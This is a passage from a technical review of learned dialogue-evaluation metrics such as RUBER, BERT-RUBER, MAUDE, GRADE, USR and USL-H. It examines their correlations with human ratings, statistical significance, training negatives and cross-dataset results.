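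Under the same assumptions, adding the referenced half helps only if its correlation, r₂, is more than 0.41 times the unreferenced half's correlation, r₁. The threshold for r₂ is 0.12 when r₁ is 0.28 and rises to 0.23 when r₁ is 0.55. A crude comparison with a reference is therefore more likely to make the combined score worse as unreferenced scorers improve.

Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the disagreement with RUBER could come from differences in data or language. For the BERT version, the use of cosine may also contribute. Reimers and Gurevych found that when they compared sentences by cosine, averaged BERT vectors had an average correlation of 0.55 across seven datasets, below the 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors. When they gave the same vectors to a trained classifier, BERT did better, with an average accuracy of 84.9% against 81.5%. A classifier can learn which positions in the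 vector matter, whereas cosine treats them all equally. Ethayarajh also reports that BERT's vectors all point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words can have a fairly high cosine.

This helps explain why BERT improved the trained half of RUBER but did little for the untrained, referenced half. It can't explain the poor result with word2vec, where the referenced half also hurt performance. Part of the reason may be that few of the chatbot's replies resembled the reference, in which case small differences in similarity would mostly be noise.

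### How certain is the improvement?

A correlation from 300 replies is only an estimate of what the scorer would achieve on other replies of the same kind. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a number with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

For n replies, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.058 for 300 replies. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.114, on each side of z. The reverse formula, r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), converts the ends of the interval back into correlations.

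RUBER's correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a z of 0.288. The interval for z runs from 0.174 to 0.401, which converts back to correlations from 0.17 to 0.38. The best scorer's correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a z of 0.618, and its interval covers correlations from 0.47 to 0.62, so the two intervals do not overlap.

The Spearman results are less clear because the intervals overlap slightly. The interval is 0.19 to 0.40 for RUBER's correlation of 0.30 and 0.35 to 0.54 for the best scorer's 0.45. These intervals follow Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), who adapt the formula for Spearman correlations in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + r²/2). They warn that the method assumes normally distributed data. Averages of three ratings on a five-point scale can't be exactly normal, so all the intervals here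 are approximate.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two scorers are equally good. Both scorers faced the same replies and ratings, so an unusual batch of replies would tend to affect them in the same way. Williams's test, which Sai and colleagues describe, takes this into account by using r₁₂, the correlation between the two scorers' outputs:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / D )

D = 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4

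K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

With 300 replies, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 1.97. The paper doesn't report r₁₂, the correlation between the two scorers' outputs, but for the difference between 0.55 and 0.28, t is 3.9 even if r₁₂ is zero, and higher if it is positive. The improvement from the full redesign is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which replies were sampled. For the change of vectors alone, from 0.28 to 0.38, t is above 1.97 only if r₁₂ is more than about 0.55. It may well be, since the designs are otherwise identical, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

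The p-values in the paper test only whether each correlation differs from zero. A month after the workshop, co-author Wei published *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), which sets a higher standard by advising researchers to use Williams's test whenever they claim that one metric improves on another.

### Choosing the winner on the test data

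Ghazarian and colleagues picked their best scorer by comparing all twelve on the 300 rated pairs, then reported its correlation on those same pairs. The 0.55 is therefore probably somewhat too high, because the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly due to chance.

Suppose all six BERT designs were equally good, with a true correlation of 0.38, their average in the table. If their errors were independent, the best of the six would reach about 0.44 by luck, well short of 0.55. Since the designs scored the same replies, their errors were probably related, which would make the effect of luck smaller. A cautious correction for choosing among twelve scorers widens the 95% interval to between 0.42 and 0.66, which is still above RUBER's 0.28.

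Choosing the design on 150 of the pairs and testing it on the other 150 would have been a better method. Training each design several times would also have helped, since the random starting weights and random negatives can change the result. Reimers and Gurevych trained each design in their pooling comparison ten times and averaged the results, whereas the dialogue paper gives one figure per design and no measure of variation between runs. That omission matters most for the smaller differences in the table, such as the 0.03 between max pooling and the recurrent network under the ranking loss.

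*Predictive Engagement*, a follow-up paper by Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2019), reports the same 0.55. This isn't a second confirmation, because they used the winning design as their baseline and tested it on the same 300 replies. Stronger evidence requires retesting the design on replies that weren't used to choose it.

### One weak chatbot

All 300 replies came from a single chatbot, and *Predictive Engagement* describes most of them as completely off-topic and senseless. A scorer could do well on such replies by detecting the off-topic ones, which is close to what negative sampling trains it to do. The correlation of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence of how well the scorer would rank replies that all make sense.

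A metric can work in one part of the quality range and fail in another. Wei divided Chinese-to-English translations into bad, average and good thirds by their human ratings. A sentence-level version of BLEU mainly distinguished the good translations and gave bad and average ones similar scores. A dialogue scorer could have the opposite weakness, but this sample contained too few good replies to reveal it.

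The confidence intervals don't account for this problem either, because they only describe what to expect from more replies by the same chatbot. Deutsch and colleagues tested such intervals for summarization metrics. They calculated 95% intervals by resampling the documents while keeping the summarization systems fixed, then checked them against new documents and new systems. The intervals contained the new correlation only 58% to 73% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of correlation. Because Ghazarian and colleagues tested only one chatbot, they couldn't measure how much their results would vary between chatbots, or tell whether BERT would still have helped with a better one.

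## How did later scorers make use of pretrained encoders?

Ghazarian and colleagues used BERT only as a source of word vectors. They describe training the layers above BERT but not BERT itself, and their scorer encoded the query and the reply separately. Later researchers changed both choices and looked for better training signals than random negatives.

Five scorers, all published in 2020, cover most of the ways to use a pretrained encoder. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues presented MAUDE in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara presented RoBERTa-eval in *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, and Phy, Zhao and Aizawa presented USL-H in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. The other two are USR (Mehri and Eskenazi) and GRADE (Huang, Ye and colleagues), each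 presented in a paper named after the scorer.

| Scorer | Encoder | How it reads context and reply | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT version of RUBER | BERT, apparently frozen | Separately | Random negatives |
| MAUDE | DistilBERT, fine-tuned | Separately, turn by turn | Random, generated and corrupted negatives |
| GRADE | BERT, fine-tuned | Together, plus a topic graph | Negatives similar to the true reply |
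| RoBERTa-eval | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Together | Random negatives, then human ratings |
| USR | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Together | Hidden words and random negatives |
| USL-H | Three BERT models, fine-tuned | Together in one model; the others see only the reply | Corrupted replies, random negatives and hidden words |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained with an improved procedure and without next-sentence prediction. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

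### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights, and only the layers above it learn to score replies. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder, so its word vectors can change to suit the task.

How well a frozen encoder works depends on its pretraining. In *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) tested eight pretrained networks without training them further. They scored each reply by the cosine similarity between its vector and the context's vector. The Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over three datasets, was 0.16 for BERT and 0.11 for RoBERTa. ELECTRA, which was pretrained to spot words that another network had replaced, did best at 0.23.

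The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the networks to estimate how probable the words in the context and reply were. RoBERTa then came first, at 0.18, and ELECTRA fell to 0.07. So no encoder is best for every kind of scorer. RoBERTa's poor result with cosine similarity is also weak evidence of how well USR and RoBERTa-eval work, since both fine-tune the encoder.

The evidence for fine-tuning is mostly indirect. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to pick the true next turn from a list of candidates, a task very similar to negative sampling, and found it important to fine-tune the whole network except its input word vectors. Sinha and colleagues first tried MAUDE with a frozen encoder and got better results when they fine-tuned everything, but they give no figures. Neither comparison used human ratings.

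### Why does reading the two texts together help?

In each layer of an encoder such as BERT, a word's vector changes through a process called attention. The layer first computes three new vectors, **q**, **k** and **v**, from each word's current vector. The core of the update for word i is then a weighted sum over all the words in the input:

new vector for word i = Σ_j a_ij **v**_j

a_ij = exp(**q**_i · **k**_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(**q**_i · **k**_m / √d)

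Here d is the number of entries in **q**. The weights a_ij are positive and add up to 1, so they determine how much each word j contributes to word i.

If the encoder reads the reply "It was a great play" alone, j runs over only those five words, but if it reads the context and reply as one text, j runs over both. When the context is "How was the theatre?", the encoder can then give "theatre" a large weight when it processes "play", and vice versa. BERT's base version computes these weights anew in each of its 12 layers.

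A scorer that encodes the context and the reply separately can compare them only after reducing each to a vector. This should be especially limiting for short replies such as "Yes, of course," which fits thousands of contexts but has the same vector in all of them.

Humeau and colleagues compared joint and separate encoding on data from ConvAI2, a chatbot competition. Each model had to pick the true reply from 20 candidates, the other 19 being random. Joint encoding was right 84.8% of the time and separate encoding 81.7%. On technical-support chats with 100 candidates, the gap was smaller, 67.4% against 66.8%. On ConvAI2, joint encoding won despite training with only 19 wrong candidates per context, against as many as 511 for separate encoding. Separate encoding can reuse the vectors of other replies in the same training batch as wrong candidates, so adding more takes little computation.

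Joint encoding is slower than separate encoding because it has to run the whole network for every pair of context and reply. A chatbot that encodes replies separately can compute the vectors for 100,000 stored replies in advance. *Uni-Encoder* (2021) speeds up joint encoding by avoiding repeated encoding of the same context. Speed matters much less for evaluation, because a scorer usually has only one reply to judge per context.

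One of USL-H's three models reads the context and reply together and predicts whether the reply is the true one. Phy and colleagues compared this model with the BERT version of RUBER on 250 replies, which four volunteers had rated for whether they made sense in context. The model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, compared with 0.52 for the BERT version of RUBER. By Williams's test, this difference is significant if the two scorers' outputs correlate at more than about 0.3, which they probably do because both learned the same task.

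Phy and colleagues suggest that the joint model can find patterns between the words of the two texts. That is plausible, but they also fine-tuned BERT in the joint model, while the BERT version of RUBER apparently leaves it frozen. The gain of 0.11 could come from either change.

### A network for the order of turns

MAUDE keeps the texts separate for a different reason. Sinha and colleagues argue that a conversation has typical transitions from one turn to the next, which an encoder misses if it treats the context as one block of text. MAUDE therefore encodes each turn with DistilBERT and reduces the result from 768 numbers to 300. A recurrent network then processes the turns in order, and max pooling combines its states into one vector. A learned matrix turns this into the context vector **c**. With **r** as the reply's vector, the score is

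s(c, r) = σ( f( [**r**, **c**, **r** ∘ **c**, **r** − **c**] ) )

where f is a small trained network and the square brackets join the four vectors end to end. The product **r** ∘ **c** is large where both vectors have large entries of the same sign, and the difference **r** − **c** shows where they disagree.

The main baseline, DistilBERT-NLI, uses the same encoder and training method without the recurrent network over turns. Another baseline was the unreferenced half of RUBER. To avoid favouring their own scorer, Sinha and colleagues collected no new ratings. They used an existing study in which people chatted with 28 versions of a chatbot and rated each whole conversation on eight qualities. They averaged each scorer's output over the turns of a conversation and computed Spearman correlations with ratings that had been adjusted for differences between raters:

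| Quality | RUBER | DistilBERT-NLI | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitiveness | 0.583 | 0.598 | 0.728 |
| Fluency | 0.322 | 0.443 | 0.370 |
| Interestingness | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.240 |
| Engagingness | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.232 |
| Making sense | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.208 |
| Listening | 0.061 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| Humanness | 0.057 | 0.129 | 0.095 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.093 | −0.039 | −0.035 |
| Mean | 0.199 | 0.230 | 0.244 |

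The table doesn't support the paper's claim that MAUDE's higher mean comes from interestingness and engagingness. MAUDE's largest correlation by far is with inquisitiveness, and RUBER did better on interestingness. Without inquisitiveness, the mean is 0.175 for MAUDE and 0.177 for DistilBERT-NLI, so the recurrent network gave no general advantage. With the unadjusted ratings, however, MAUDE was ahead on six of the eight qualities.

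The figures are also imprecise. If each of the 28 chatbot versions supplied one data point, the 95% interval around MAUDE's 0.24 for interestingness would run from about −0.15 to 0.56, which is much wider than the differences between the scorers.

### Corrupted replies and look-alikes

Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE with six kinds of negative examples. Three are made by shuffling, deleting or repeating words in the true reply. The other three are well-formed replies that belong elsewhere: a turn from another conversation, a chatbot's reply to another context, and a paraphrase of another reply. The researchers made the paraphrases by translating a reply into another language and back. They also used a paraphrase of the true reply as an extra positive example, so that MAUDE would learn to accept different wordings.

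MAUDE uses the same cross-entropy loss as the best BERT version of RUBER and averages the second term over all the negatives. The paper prints log(−s) in that term instead of the standard log(1 − s). This must be a mistake, since s lies between 0 and 1 and a negative number has no real logarithm.

Sinha and colleagues tested the scorers by subtracting the score of an altered or substituted reply from the score of the true reply. The difference should be near 0 for a paraphrase and large for a bad reply.

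| Reply compared with the true one | RUBER | DistilBERT-NLI | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the true reply | 0.249 | 0.024 | 0.070 |
| Chatbot's reply to the same context | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.308 |
| Turn from another conversation | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.287 |
| Chatbot's reply to another context | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.585 |
| Words deleted | 0.342 | 0.261 | 0.300 |
| Words shuffled | 0.392 | 0.671 | 0.726 |
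| Words repeated | 0.432 | 0.782 | 0.872 |

The paper also treats a small difference as the desired result for a chatbot's reply to the same context, assuming that this reply means the same as the true one. A weak chatbot's reply often has a different meaning, so that row is hard to interpret.

The pretrained encoder clearly helped with paraphrases and with shuffled or repeated words, but DistilBERT-NLI was no better than RUBER at spotting a turn from another conversation. The difference between MAUDE's average scores for true replies and for turns from other conversations was nearly twice RUBER's, but this overstates the improvement because MAUDE uses a wider range of scores. MAUDE gave true replies 0.91 on average, whereas RUBER gave them 0.43, so RUBER's difference could not exceed 0.43. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of the scores gives 1.08 for MAUDE and 0.72 for RUBER,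 which is still an advantage for MAUDE, but a smaller one.

The choice of negatives mattered at least as much as the encoder. When Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE with only damaged-word replies as negatives, it gave turns from other conversations an average score of 0.97, almost as high as true replies. When they used only well-formed negatives, it scored such turns 0.40 below true replies, but deleting words from a reply lowered its score by only 0.06. Training on both kinds made MAUDE less sensitive to off-topic replies than training on well-formed negatives alone, reducing the difference for turns from other conversations to 0.29.

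Huang and colleagues made GRADE's negatives harder by choosing ones that resembled the true reply. They used a search engine to find related utterances in the training data and took one from the middle of the results. For a second negative, they drew 1,000 utterances at random, kept the five whose BERT vectors were closest to the true reply's, and picked one of those. Both methods deliberately supply the hard negatives that RUBER's training included only by chance. *PONE* (2020) also replaced random negatives with ones found using BERT.

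GRADE's other new part compares topics. It extracts keywords from the context and the reply and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Each keyword starts with a ConceptNet vector, to which GRADE adds information from concepts one and two links away. It then connects every context keyword to every reply keyword with the weight

1 / (number of links on the shortest path between them in ConceptNet)

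GRADE gives the connection between two keywords a weight of 0.5 if they are two links apart and 0.2 if they are five links apart. A graph network applies attention along these connections, so closely related keywords influence each other more. GRADE averages the resulting vectors and joins this average to the vector BERT produces from the context and reply together. A small network then computes the score. Training uses RUBER's ranking loss with a margin of 0.1.

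Huang and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained every version five times on DailyDialog. These are averages of Pearson and Spearman correlations for two chatbots:

| Version of GRADE | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.281 |
| Without the topic graph | 0.254 |
| With random negatives | 0.215 |

The harder negatives contributed more than twice as much as the graph. They helped almost entirely with the chatbot that generated its own replies, where the Pearson correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.36. For the chatbot that retrieved stored replies, the correlation stayed at 0.23. The graph is also weak on short replies, because a reply such as "Yes, of course" may contain no keywords. Huang and colleagues show one such case, in which GRADE's score was far from the human rating.

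In the main comparison on DailyDialog, GRADE averaged 0.294 and the BERT version of RUBER averaged 0.184. On ConvAI2, which neither had seen in training, GRADE averaged 0.579 and the BERT version of RUBER 0.203. On a third set, of conversations about emotional situations, the averages were 0.298 and −0.080. The human judgments behind these figures are unusually good for the field, with eight to ten crowd workers rating each of 1,200 replies.

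Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking loss doesn't make scores comparable across contexts, and they think this is why their correlations varied between training runs.

### Adding a few hundred human ratings

Zhao and colleagues returned to human ratings, which ADEM had used, but only for a second stage of training. RoBERTa-eval first learns from about 130,000 examples of true and random replies in DailyDialog, then from 720 rated replies. The encoder reads the context c and the reply r as one text and produces a vector **d**, from which a small network with a sigmoid at the end computes

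score = 4 × network(**d**) + 1

This puts the score on the raters' scale of 1 to 5.

The rated replies came from 100 contexts, each with its true reply, a random reply and 18 replies from six chatbots with three settings each. Four crowd workers rated each of 900 replies for appropriateness. They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues then deleted 895 of the 3,600 ratings as outliers, which raised α to 0.82. Deleting ratings that disagree with the rest is bound to raise agreement, so the higher α is not evidence that the workers were reliable.

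On the 90 replies held back for testing, the Pearson correlations were:

| Scorer | Without human ratings | With 720 rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| RUBER, unreferenced half | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| RUBER, blended | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa-eval | – | 0.64 |

The fairest comparison is between RoBERTa-eval's correlation of 0.64 and RUBER's 0.43, since both scorers work without a reference and learned from the same ratings. With only 90 replies, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.50 to 0.75 for RoBERTa-eval and 0.25 to 0.59 for RUBER. The difference is still significant under Williams's test if the two scorers' outputs correlate at more than about 0.15, which is very likely. RoBERTa-eval's correlation was still 0.62 after the researchers removed the true replies from the test, so it wasn't just recognising human writing.

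This comparison changes several things at once, because RUBER here uses recurrent networks and encodes the texts separately, while RoBERTa-eval uses RoBERTa-large and encodes them together. The paper also doesn't specify whether the test contexts differed from the training contexts. With 900 replies to at most 100 contexts, some overlap is likely unless the researchers prevented it.

The number of ratings seems to matter little, since RoBERTa-eval did nearly as well with about 100 rated replies as with 720. The ratings may mainly teach it how to use the five-point scale, because it has already learned to recognise relevant replies. This would fit the paper's finding that RoBERTa-eval's scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of relevance but only 0.09 with ratings of grammar.

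Zhao and colleagues also collected ratings for PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. They trained on one dataset and tested on the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa-eval, Pearson | RUBER, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | DailyDialog | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog | PersonaChat | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| PersonaChat | PersonaChat | 0.75 | 0.58 |
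| PersonaChat | DailyDialog | 0.50 | 0.06 |

RUBER almost stopped working on the other dataset, but RoBERTa-eval did not. Pretraining on a wide range of text is a likely reason, but RUBER's 0.37 comes from the version without human ratings, so the ratings may also explain part of the gap between 0.69 and 0.12.

Oddly, a scorer trained on DailyDialog did better on PersonaChat. GRADE showed the same pattern on ConvAI2, which is built from PersonaChat. This is probably because bad replies are easier to recognise in PersonaChat. Mehri and Eskenazi observe that weak replies there usually either fail to use the character description or don't fit the context. A high correlation on PersonaChat is therefore less impressive than the same figure on DailyDialog.

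### Separate models for separate qualities

A single score doesn't tell a developer whether a reply is ungrammatical, off topic or merely dull. Mehri and Eskenazi designed USR to measure such qualities separately and then combine them. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict hidden words in the conversations of the dataset they wanted to evaluate. For a reply of n words, USR hides one word at a time and adds up the log probabilities that RoBERTa gives to the correct words:

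log p(word 1 | context and the rest of the reply) + … + log p(word n | context and the rest of the reply)

An unnatural reply contains words that are hard to predict, so its total is low. The total also falls with each extra word, which penalizes long replies.

USR's other two models learn to tell true replies from random ones. One reads the reply with the conversation, and the other with a fact the reply should use. Mehri and Eskenazi expect these models to penalise dull replies as well as irrelevant ones. A reply such as "I agree" turns up about equally often as a true reply and as a random negative, so the best prediction for it is a probability near 0.5.

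A regression combines the results into an overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi call USR unsupervised, but they fitted this regression to human ratings of five qualities and of overall quality. Dialogue researchers supplied the ratings, three for each reply, on 60 contexts from PersonaChat and 60 from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about facts. The Spearman correlations with overall quality were:

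| Scorer | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Hidden words only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| True or random, given the conversation | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| USR, combined | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On Topical-Chat, only USR's full combination clearly beat METEOR. On PersonaChat, the model that distinguishes true replies from random ones did slightly better alone than the combination. The paper's abstract reports this single model's score, 0.48, as USR's result on PersonaChat.

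Mehri and Eskenazi also report a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0 on both datasets. They computed it over five sources of replies for Topical-Chat and four for PersonaChat. One source in each was a person, whose replies averaged 4.8 out of 5. A random ordering of four sources is correct one time in 24. A simple word-overlap measure also reached 1.0 on PersonaChat, although its turn-level correlation was only 0.14.

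USL-H combines its three models differently. The first judges whether a reply is understandable, and was trained on ordinary utterances and ones with shuffled, missing or repeated words. The second, the joint model, judges whether the reply makes sense in context. The third measures how specific the reply is by hiding its words one at a time and checking how hard they are to predict, on the assumption that specific replies contain less predictable words. USR treats such words as a sign of unnatural language, so they lower a reply's score in USR but raise it in USL-H.

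Phy and colleagues reasoned that detail is worthless in a reply that makes no sense. They therefore multiply the specificity score s_L by the sense score s_S:

score = α₁s_U + α₂s_S + α₃s_S s_L

Here s_U is the understandability score and the three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a clear and detailed but off-topic reply with s_U = 0.9, s_S = 0.1 and s_L = 0.9 scores 0.36 under this formula, compared with 0.63 under a plain average.

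On the 250 replies that the volunteers had rated, the Pearson correlations with overall quality were:

| Scorer | Pearson |
|---|---|
| BERT version of RUBER | 0.580 |
| Sense model alone | 0.687 |
| Plain average of the three models | 0.634 |
| USL-H, equal weights | 0.685 |
| USL-H, weights from human ratings | 0.702 |

The formula works better than a plain average, but USL-H improves on the sense model alone by only 0.015, and that gain depends on weights that Phy and colleagues took from ratings of the same replies. In both USR and USL-H, most of the agreement with human raters can come from one model that takes the context and reply together as input and is trained to reject random replies.

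The separate models still make a scorer easier to adapt. Phy and colleagues replaced specificity with a measure of emotion and used each scorer to choose the best of 100 chatbot replies to each of 50 contexts. Crowd workers then picked the reply that made more sense and showed more understanding of the other person's feelings. They preferred the emotional version's choice in 30 cases and the original USL-H's in 4, with 16 ties. The emotional version beat the BERT version of RUBER, which has no measure of emotion, by only 19 to 17.

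Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to whole conversations in *FineD-Eval*. They argue that averaging the scores of single turns, as MAUDE's evaluation did, misses faults that appear only across several turns. Their three RoBERTa models read a complete conversation and score its coherence, likability and depth. Each learns by ranking pairs of human conversations that the researchers sorted automatically into better and worse. For coherence, some of the worse ones are real conversations with their turns shuffled. Averaged over three datasets, the combined scores agreed with human ratings about 16% better than the best earlier scorer's did.

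## Do contextual representations help more when the replies are better?

The scorers from 2019 and 2020 were hard to compare because their developers had tested them on different data. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics, including RUBER and its BERT version, BERT-RUBER, on ten datasets of human-rated replies and conversations. BERT-RUBER agreed better with human raters than RUBER did on all six datasets where they could test both, and its advantage was largest where the replies came from better chatbots. Yeh and colleagues argue that judging such replies takes a deeper understanding of meaning, which pretrained models provide.

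BERT-RUBER had a larger advantage over RUBER on the better chatbots' replies, but this was because RUBER stopped working on them. On average, BERT-RUBER did worse on those replies too.

### Ten datasets, from weak chatbots to strong ones

Most of the datasets are named after the scorer whose developers collected the ratings. DSTC6 and DSTC9 come from the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring research competition.

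| Dataset | Rated items | Average context, words | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, Topical-Chat | 300 | 236 | Transformer |
| USR, PersonaChat | 240 | 98 | Sequence-to-sequence network, LSTM language model, memory network |
| DSTC6, Twitter | 40,000 | 31 | LSTM sequence-to-sequence networks |
| HolisticEval, DailyDialog | 200 | 14 | LSTM sequence-to-sequence network |
| PredictiveEngage, DailyDialog | 600 | 12 | LSTM sequence-to-sequence network, people |
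| GRADE, ConvAI2 | 600 | 23 | Transformer, DialoGPT, two retrieval systems |
| GRADE, DailyDialog | 300 | 25 | Transformer, retrieval system |
| GRADE, EmpatheticDialogues | 300 | 28 | Transformer, retrieval system |
| FED | 500 | 87 | Meena, Mitsuku |
| DSTC9 | 2,200 | 232 | PLATO, DialoGPT and others |

An LSTM is a recurrent network similar to RUBER's GRU, and a Transformer, like BERT, is a network built from attention layers. DialoGPT, Meena and PLATO were large neural chatbots from Microsoft, Google and Baidu. Mitsuku was an older chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike conversation.

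Yeh and colleagues reason that a simple chatbot's bad replies are easy to detect because they are often ungrammatical or use irrelevant words. Comparing their words with a reference reply can be enough. Better chatbots make fewer of these mistakes, so a metric has to measure whether a fluent reply suits the context. Results for METEOR, a word-matching metric, fit this argument. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.34 and 0.25 on the two USR datasets and 0.31 on DSTC6, but only 0.10 to 0.15 on the three GRADE datasets.

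If the argument is right, BERT's vectors should also help most on the GRADE data. BERTScore, which Yeh and colleagues cite, matches each word of a reply to the most similar word of the reference by comparing their BERT vectors. It averaged 0.13 on the GRADE datasets, only slightly above METEOR's 0.12. On the two USR datasets and DSTC6, it averaged 0.27, below METEOR's 0.30. BERTScore therefore did better relative to METEOR on the GRADE data, as predicted, but the difference is too small to support the argument much.

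### RUBER against BERT-RUBER

The comparison between RUBER and BERT-RUBER gives clearer results. These are turn-level correlations:

| Dataset | RUBER, Pearson | BERT-RUBER, Pearson | Gain, Pearson | Gain, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.247 | 0.342 | 0.095 | 0.089 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.131 | 0.266 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| DSTC6, Twitter | 0.114 | 0.204 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| GRADE, ConvAI2 | −0.027 | 0.309 | 0.336 | 0.356 |
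| GRADE, DailyDialog | −0.084 | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| GRADE, EmpatheticDialogues | −0.078 | 0.163 | 0.241 | 0.187 |

BERT-RUBER's average gain in Pearson correlation over RUBER is 0.11 on the USR and DSTC6 data and 0.27 on the GRADE data. RUBER's average correlation drops from 0.16 on the USR and DSTC6 data to −0.06 on the GRADE data, where none of its three correlations differs significantly from zero. BERT-RUBER's average drops less, from 0.27 to 0.20, but its correlations on two of the three GRADE datasets are only 0.13 and 0.16, which is too low for judging individual replies.

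BERT-RUBER kept some of its accuracy on replies from better chatbots, while RUBER kept none. That is a useful advantage, but it doesn't mean contextual scorers work best on good replies.

The average gains differ by 0.16, more than twice the standard error of the difference even if the outputs of RUBER and BERT-RUBER are unrelated, so random sampling of replies is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of datasets could more plausibly explain it. If the six gains were unrelated to the chatbots, the three largest would still all fall on the GRADE datasets one time in 20. The GRADE datasets also share a research team, a rating question and some of their chatbots, so their results are not independent.

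### Was it the quality of the replies?

The division into simpler and better chatbots is not entirely clear, because Yeh and colleagues list the Transformer sequence-to-sequence model among the simple generators in the USR data and among the better ones in the GRADE data. Only GRADE's ConvAI2 replies come partly from clearly stronger chatbots, DialoGPT and a retrieval system built on BERT. The gain was largest on those replies, as expected if the argument is right, but they are only one dataset.

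The USR data also include some of the best replies in the comparison, the new human ones that Mehri and Eskenazi added for every context. These averaged 4.8 out of 5, while the chatbots' replies averaged 2.29 to 2.76 on Topical-Chat and 2.98 to 3.47 on PersonaChat. The Topical-Chat data have 300 replies to 60 contexts, or five per context, which matches four chatbot replies plus the new human one. The PersonaChat data have four replies per context, which fits the same pattern. A scorer could therefore do fairly well on these datasets just by recognising human writing.

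Context length also differs between the datasets, but it probably doesn't explain the pattern. Contexts average 236 words in Topical-Chat and 31 in DSTC6, yet BERT-RUBER's advantage was almost the same on both (0.095 and 0.090). The GRADE contexts are about as short as those in DSTC6, but the advantage was more than twice as large on GRADE.

The training data could matter more. The developers of both scorers had released no trained models, so Yeh and colleagues trained their own on DailyDialog. Zhao and colleagues had already found that RUBER did poorly on PersonaChat when trained on DailyDialog. Poor transfer could explain why RUBER failed on ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues. It can't explain the −0.08 on GRADE's DailyDialog replies, because those conversations come from the same source as the training data.

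Retraining also makes the results less certain. Huang and colleagues had tested BERT-RUBER on the same EmpatheticDialogues replies and found an average correlation of −0.08, while Yeh and colleagues found 0.16. The difference of 0.24 is as large as BERT-RUBER's advantage over RUBER on that dataset. Part of it may come from how the correlations were calculated, because Huang and colleagues averaged over the two chatbots, while Yeh and colleagues apparently pooled all the replies. But the correlation for GRADE, whose trained model was publicly available, barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, so the training run is the more likely cause.

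Yeh and colleagues list both scorers as needing a reference reply, so the retest also used the blended versions. Ghazarian and colleagues had found that blending lowered the correlation of both. METEOR's low correlations suggest that comparison with a reference helped little on the GRADE data, so the referenced half may have pulled RUBER's correlations towards zero there. Switching to BERT changes the vectors in both halves of the scorer, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the unreferenced half.

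Yeh and colleagues also list a ranking loss for BERT-RUBER, although its best design in the original experiment used cross-entropy. Using the same loss for both scorers makes the effect of the vectors easier to isolate, but BERT-RUBER's low correlations on the GRADE data may therefore understate what its best design could do.

Yeh and colleagues report that most metrics did best on the datasets on which their developers had originally tested them. Among the six datasets with reference replies, the GRADE scorer had its highest correlation, 0.57, on its developers' ConvAI2 replies and its lowest, 0.12, on DSTC6. They suggest that this happens because developers train on similar conversations, design for features they have noticed in their data, or tune their settings on it. Mehri and colleagues think that much of this over-optimisation is inadvertent. The comparison between RUBER and BERT-RUBER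 is unaffected, since neither scorer's developers had tested it on any of the six datasets, but the problem weakens a supporting argument that Yeh and colleagues base on USR's good results on GRADE's ConvAI2 replies. ConvAI2 is built from PersonaChat, one of the two sources that USR's developers worked with.

PONE improves on BERT-RUBER's negative examples. It gained only 0.01 to 0.05 over BERT-RUBER on the GRADE data, though Yeh and colleagues write that this improvement "proves" that PONE models meaning better. Its largest gain, 0.11, was on the PersonaChat replies, which came from simple chatbots and people.

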